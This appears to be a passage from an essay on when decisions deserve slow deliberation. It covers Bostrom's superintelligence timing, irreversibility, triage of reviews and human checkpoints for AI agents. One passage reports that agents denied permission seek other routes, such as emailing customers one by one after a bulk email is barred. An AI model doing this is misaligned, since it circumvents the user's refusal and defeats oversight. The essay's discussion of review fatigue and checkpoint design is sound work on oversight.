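| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

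In Bostrom's models, a short wait is enough if safety research progresses quickly. If it progresses slowly, waiting isn't worthwhile unless the initial risk is very high, because too many people die while the risk hardly falls. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system ready, because they can then test the actual system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and possibly pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years in his models. Such a pause is closer in length to the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal than to a long reflection.

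The formula is about safety, but p₀ could also stand for the chance that a step is a terrible moral mistake. Moral change has often taken generations, so reflection might halve that chance only every 50 years. If it did, and the mistake were as bad for people alive today as dying, waiting would be worthwhile only if the initial chance were above about 62%. On these assumptions, slow moral reflection almost never justifies delaying a cure for ageing.

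But people can postpone some uses of a technology without postponing others. Bostrom models superintelligence as a single launch, whereas a government could approve new medicines quickly and still forbid anyone to claim other star systems. The deaths count against delaying the medicines, but they count against delaying the claims only if the two can't be separated. That might be true if a superintelligence that can cure ageing can't be controlled.

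Critics have attacked the paper mainly for how others might use it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader expects people to quote the paper in favour of acceleration, although it explicitly recommends no policy. A reply describes concern for existing people as only one part of a more plausible moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65. In Bostrom's analysis, older people generally have more reason than younger people to want an early launch, depending on how likely they think it is to kill them.

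Bostrom also explains how a brief pause could go on indefinitely. A launch may look too frightening whenever its date arrives, so people put it off again, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy and young enough to wait decades, because others in good health would replace them by the time they grew old.

### When waiting is irreversible too

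In the example with the rival, not acting left everything as it was unless someone else acted. Often, though, things change on their own, so waiting can also have permanent effects. In the OECD's example, a government that waits for better science before cutting emissions avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet warms in the meantime, and some of that damage is permanent.

The probability r can then stand for the chance that events settle the matter first. Someone deciding whether to try a risky treatment for a dying patient has no rival, but still can't wait until r reaches one. The value of −20 may also be far too mild. If losing the chance to act costs 100, waiting is worth 60 − 160r, and it is no longer better than acting now once r reaches 0.25.

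It can be hard to tell which choice counts as waiting. Suppose a company runs millions of digital minds while its ethics board takes ten years to decide whether they can suffer. If they do suffer, nobody can undo that suffering. The company could have kept the choice open by not creating the minds until the board had decided.

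## Choosing which decisions get slow deliberation

Most decisions don't deserve even ten minutes of an ethics board's time, though a rare one may deserve ten years. People can properly consider only a limited number of questions a year, as in the queue model, so time they spend on an easy question delays a hard one. Triage means sorting decisions by how much slow deliberation each should get.

Reviewing everything also makes reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 3.8 for Devin. People who reviewed several agents became more lenient with most of them by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, though the agents may also have improved together. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems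 involving agents and people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

### One-way and two-way doors

In Amazon's 2015 shareholder letter, Jeff Bezos sorted decisions by whether they can be reversed. He called consequential, nearly irreversible decisions one-way doors, and wanted people to make them slowly, after wide consultation. He considered most decisions two-way doors, which can be reversed and which capable individuals or small groups should make quickly. He thought large companies tend to use the slow process for both, and so experiment too little.

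In a footnote, Bezos called the opposite mistake, rushing through one-way doors, less interesting because companies that do it habitually fail before they get large. But these companies can harm people before they fail, and a ministry or an army can keep making the mistake for decades because other people suffer the consequences.

Irreversibility is a good reason to go slowly before clearing an ancient forest. It matters mainly when the loss is large, or when nothing could replace what is lost, such as a species of tiger. Strictly speaking, every choice is irreversible, since someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, but doesn't call for a special policy.

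Often each option has consequences that can't be reversed. Sunstein's example is climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own.

### Other reasons to go slowly

Scale can turn a minor error into a serious one. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme automatically estimated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. A clerk who did this once would have wronged one person, but in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The number of people affected can also be a misleading guide to how much deliberation a decision needs. Removing the wrong kidney harms only one person, but it is far more serious than changing the font in an app used by a billion people.

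Morally new questions deserve time because people have no settled answer to reuse, as with embryo research in 1982. Familiar questions can also deserve time, because the settled answer may be wrong. By the summer of 1945, American officials were used to bombing cities, and a rule that reserved reflection for new questions would have let them continue without reflecting.

A decision may also need more time if it affects people who have no say in it, such as children, prisoners or foreigners. This rule would have given Stimson's committee a reason to stop and consider the families living around the war plants. On its own, though, it covers too many decisions. A canteen's lunch order affects animals, and almost any new building affects people not yet born. Delay can also hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, such as a baby with meningitis.

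Disagreement among informed people suggests that a question is hard, and it was one reason for Ireland to have a citizens' assembly spend five weekends on abortion. But people with a stake in the answer can manufacture disagreement. A tobacco company wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo, when the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong. Agreement can also mislead, as it did when many respected scientists supported eugenics.

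The harm that waiting could cause is a reason to hurry, as when a doctor gives antibiotics before the test results arrive. In 1976 the US government feared a deadly flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people within about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and several hundred of those people developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the government, criticised officials for treating vaccine production and vaccination as one decision. Only production was urgent, since the government could have stored the doses until there were signs of an outbreak.

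Finally, more thought is useless if it would not change the answer. Parents choosing between two equally promising treatments for a sick child face a grave decision, but if no new evidence is coming, another week of thought will not help them. However, people are bad at predicting whether they will change their minds. Ralph Bard's committee advised an atomic attack without prior warning, and about four weeks later he came to oppose attacking without one.

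### Four decisions compared

| | An agent buys a refundable coat | A company replaces a department with agents | An AI-assisted strike | Legal status for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo it? | Yes, for a few weeks | Partly, until the staff have moved on | No | With difficulty, once others rely on it |
| Scale | One buyer, a small sum | Dozens of jobs, perhaps many customers | From one life to hundreds | Possibly millions of systems, and everyone who uses them |
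| Is it morally new? | No | Partly | Killing is not, but relying on software is | Yes |
| Who has no say? | Hardly anyone | Staff without a union | Civilians nearby | The systems, if they have interests |
| Do informed people disagree? | No | Somewhat | Often, about acceptable harm to civilians | Deeply |
| Cost of waiting | The coat may sell out | Some months of wages, or ground lost to a rival | None for a fixed building, lives if a launcher is about to fire | Unknown, but grave if the systems can suffer |
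| Could thought change it? | Rarely | Quite possibly | Yes, if it includes checking the target | Yes, over years |
| Suitable pace | No pause, but a right to cancel | Months, starting with a trial | Rules in advance, then a check of each target | Years, with temporary protections |

Buying a coat needs little deliberation if it can be returned for a refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is stricter and lists all payments among the actions that need the owner's fresh approval. That makes sense if someone may have hijacked the agent, because a thief won't return the money.

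Whether a company can reverse a decision to replace a department's staff with AI depends on whose losses count. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered. Klarna could reverse its decision, but renewed hiring does not restore the home of someone who lost it after losing their job.

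The criteria conflict most sharply over the strike, which is irreversible and may kill people who have no say, but may also be urgent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a launcher will fire in two minutes and a proper check takes ten, the ratio is 0.2. When the ratio is below one, nobody can properly review each action, so people must decide beforehand whether to automate such actions or forbid them. Such rules carry the same risk as the standing order of July 1945. But many strikes aren't urgent. A building such as the school in Minab can't move, so planners usually have time to check it.

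Legal status for AI systems is new, and informed people disagree about it, which is a reason to wait. But if the systems can suffer, waiting could harm them. Inexpensive steps that people can later reverse ease this conflict. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up each model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This avoids destroying something that might turn out to matter, while leaving the question of the models' status open.

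A committee should sometimes spend its next free hour on a less serious question. Suppose it can spend 20 hours on legal status, with a 1% chance of avoiding 10,000 units of harm, or four hours on the department, with a 30% chance of avoiding 200 units. The first option avoids an expected 5 units of harm per hour, and the second avoids 15.

Legal status: 0.01 × 10,000 / 20 = 5 per hour

Department: 0.30 × 200 / 4 = 15 per hour

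The committee should take the department's case first, although the harm at stake is only a fiftieth as large. But if similar cases keep arriving, it will never get to the question of legal status. An institution that prioritizes only quick results will neglect questions that take years, so it needs to reserve some time for them or give them to a separate body, as Britain did with embryo research.

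### When to pause

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Tobias Reichel and colleagues argue that a pause helps only when people know enough to judge and can still influence the result. They distinguish speed, which is output per unit of time, from pace, which is how a project spreads that speed over time. In their example, an agent chooses a piece of outside software and builds components and tests that depend on it. A developer who steps in before the agent has compared the options may not know enough to choose, and one who waits until the work is finished may have to redo much of it. This suggests pausing after the agent compares the options and before it starts building. Reichel and colleagues draw on a review of 20 sources and have not yet tested the idea in an experiment.

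Similarly, the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe the irreversible commitments of resources that a project would involve. Sunstein writes that courts have insisted that agencies do this before making those commitments. An AI agent that asks for approval only after an irreversible step provides "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it.

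In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to interrupt an agent during a long task. In a simplified example of the trade-off, an agent takes 30 steps of half a minute each, and each step has a 2% chance of going wrong. A check takes the user one minute, and after a mistake the agent must redo everything from that step onwards, this time correctly.

| When the user checks | Expected time for checks and repairs |
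|---|---|
| After every step | 30.3 minutes |
| Only at the end | 4.9 minutes |
| Halfway and at the end | 4.2 minutes |

In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues found that adding checks along the way cut the time for a task by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the extra checks. But their formula for placing checks minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo steps it gets wrong. A step that can't be undone, such as sending money, needs a check before it, wherever the formula would place one.

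When one step is disputed, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the steps that depend on it. For example, a company could keep testing its agents on old complaints while it consults the staff about their jobs.

### Sorting by machine

Software can decide which cases to slow down. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse "selective friction", in which an official always sees an AI's prediction but gets a yellow flag when the AI is unsure. If p is the predicted chance that a borrower will repay, they measure uncertainty as

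H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the AI is certain and 1 when p is 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, the system flags every prediction between about 32% and 68%. The official would have to look harder at an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying but not at one with an 80% chance.

An AI is often less certain about groups that are rare in its data, so it may flag more of their applications. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that when lenders overrule uncertain predictions, most of their changes are no better than random or favour people who were already better off. They still prefer flagging these predictions to hiding them, mainly for legal reasons, but say it is unclear whether flags improve decisions.

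Selective friction can also affect cases it wasn't meant to slow. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, had 100 people answer questions with optional help from an AI. In subjects where a participant had beaten the AI on a short quiz, the system asked whether they really wanted its answer and made them click again. Participants used the AI less in those subjects and were about as accurate as before, but they also used it less in biology, where no second click was required.

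The larger problem for moral triage is that a yellow flag measures doubt about a fact. An AI could assign a 99% probability to a grant being related to diversity, and therefore raise no flag, even though it is far from obvious that anyone should cancel the grant.

A machine could instead sort decisions by whether they can be reversed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million single actions by AI agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. If that figure is right, a classifier that is 95% accurate on both reversible and irreversible actions would flag 76 of the 80 irreversible actions in every 10,000, along with 496 reversible ones. People would then review 572 actions instead of 10,000, but four irreversible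 actions would go unreviewed. About seven in eight review requests would be false alarms, enough that some people would stop reading the requests.

### Small steps that add up

Sorting decisions one at a time into fast and slow fails when the harm comes from their combined effect. Suppose a company dismisses no one from a department of 40 but gives an AI agent the work of each person who leaves. At two departures a month, the department is empty after 20 months, though nobody decided to close it. The company could have reversed any single step by hiring a replacement, but at some point too few people remained to train newcomers. Greenhouse gases build up in a similar way. Sunstein notes that carbon dioxide in the air can keep increasing even while emissions fall.

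Anthropic's 0.8% figure has the same limitation, because the company rated each action alone and could not see how the actions combined. People can also split a large step into smaller ones on purpose, and an agent may do so without bad intent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents look for another way when a user denies them permission. For example, an agent barred from emailing 500 customers at once could email them one by one.

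The remedy is to add up the steps taken since the last review. Ireland used to require an environmental assessment for new peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares, so a series of smaller sites could drain a bog without any assessment. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states had to consider such combined effects when setting thresholds. The company could likewise review its plan after every fifth departure. Someone still has to choose what to count, which is hard when the steps look unrelated or different organisations take them.

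### Labels and emergencies

People who dislike delay can avoid it by describing a decision as routine. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS, a flight-control feature of the 737 MAX, a new function could mean more certification and training work. They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Two crashes in which MCAS played a part killed 346 people. HUD's instructions, which treated deletion as the default, had a similar bias.

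They can also declare an emergency, as President Trump did for energy in January 2025, although the United States was producing more oil than any country ever had. The Interior Department then offered energy and mining projects environmental impact statements in about 28 days instead of roughly two years. In May it approved a uranium mine in Utah after a shorter kind of assessment that took 11 days. People who think environmental review had become far too slow may welcome this, but the declaration didn't settle whether they are right.

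Under a better rule, officials could postpone a review in an emergency but not cancel it. An official could act at once, but the permission would expire after, say, 30 days unless an ordinary review extended it. This works for a travel ban or a temporary power to detain suspects. A missile strike can't be undone, so the rules for strikes need to be stricter beforehand.

### Who sorts

The principal knows the decision best but also has the most to gain from calling it routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves much of the sorting to the organisations that use AI agents, which would match human oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. This is practical for decisions about coats and code, but it is a weak safeguard when the organisation wants speed and other people bear the risk, as with the humanities grants.

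Having one employee choose which decisions get slow deliberation may only shift the blame to that person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a legal analysis in which the human overseer becomes a "liability sponge", responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. An outside body would be more independent, but decisions would soon back up if it had to sort every one.

An auditor could check a random sample of the decisions an agency labels routine. Suppose the agency labels 1,000 decisions routine and 20 of them are not. An auditor who examines 5% of the 1,000 has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 10%, the chance is about 88%. The agency can't tell which files the auditor will open, so it has a reason to label all of them honestly, provided that it faces a penalty when the auditor finds a false label.

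The people affected could also have a right to demand a slower review. The scholars whose grants DOGE cancelled knew at once that the decision wasn't routine for them. A rule could allow one review with a fixed end date, so that objectors couldn't block everything. Animals and people not yet born can't use such a right, so somebody would have to use it for them, much as an ombudsman acts for children in some countries.
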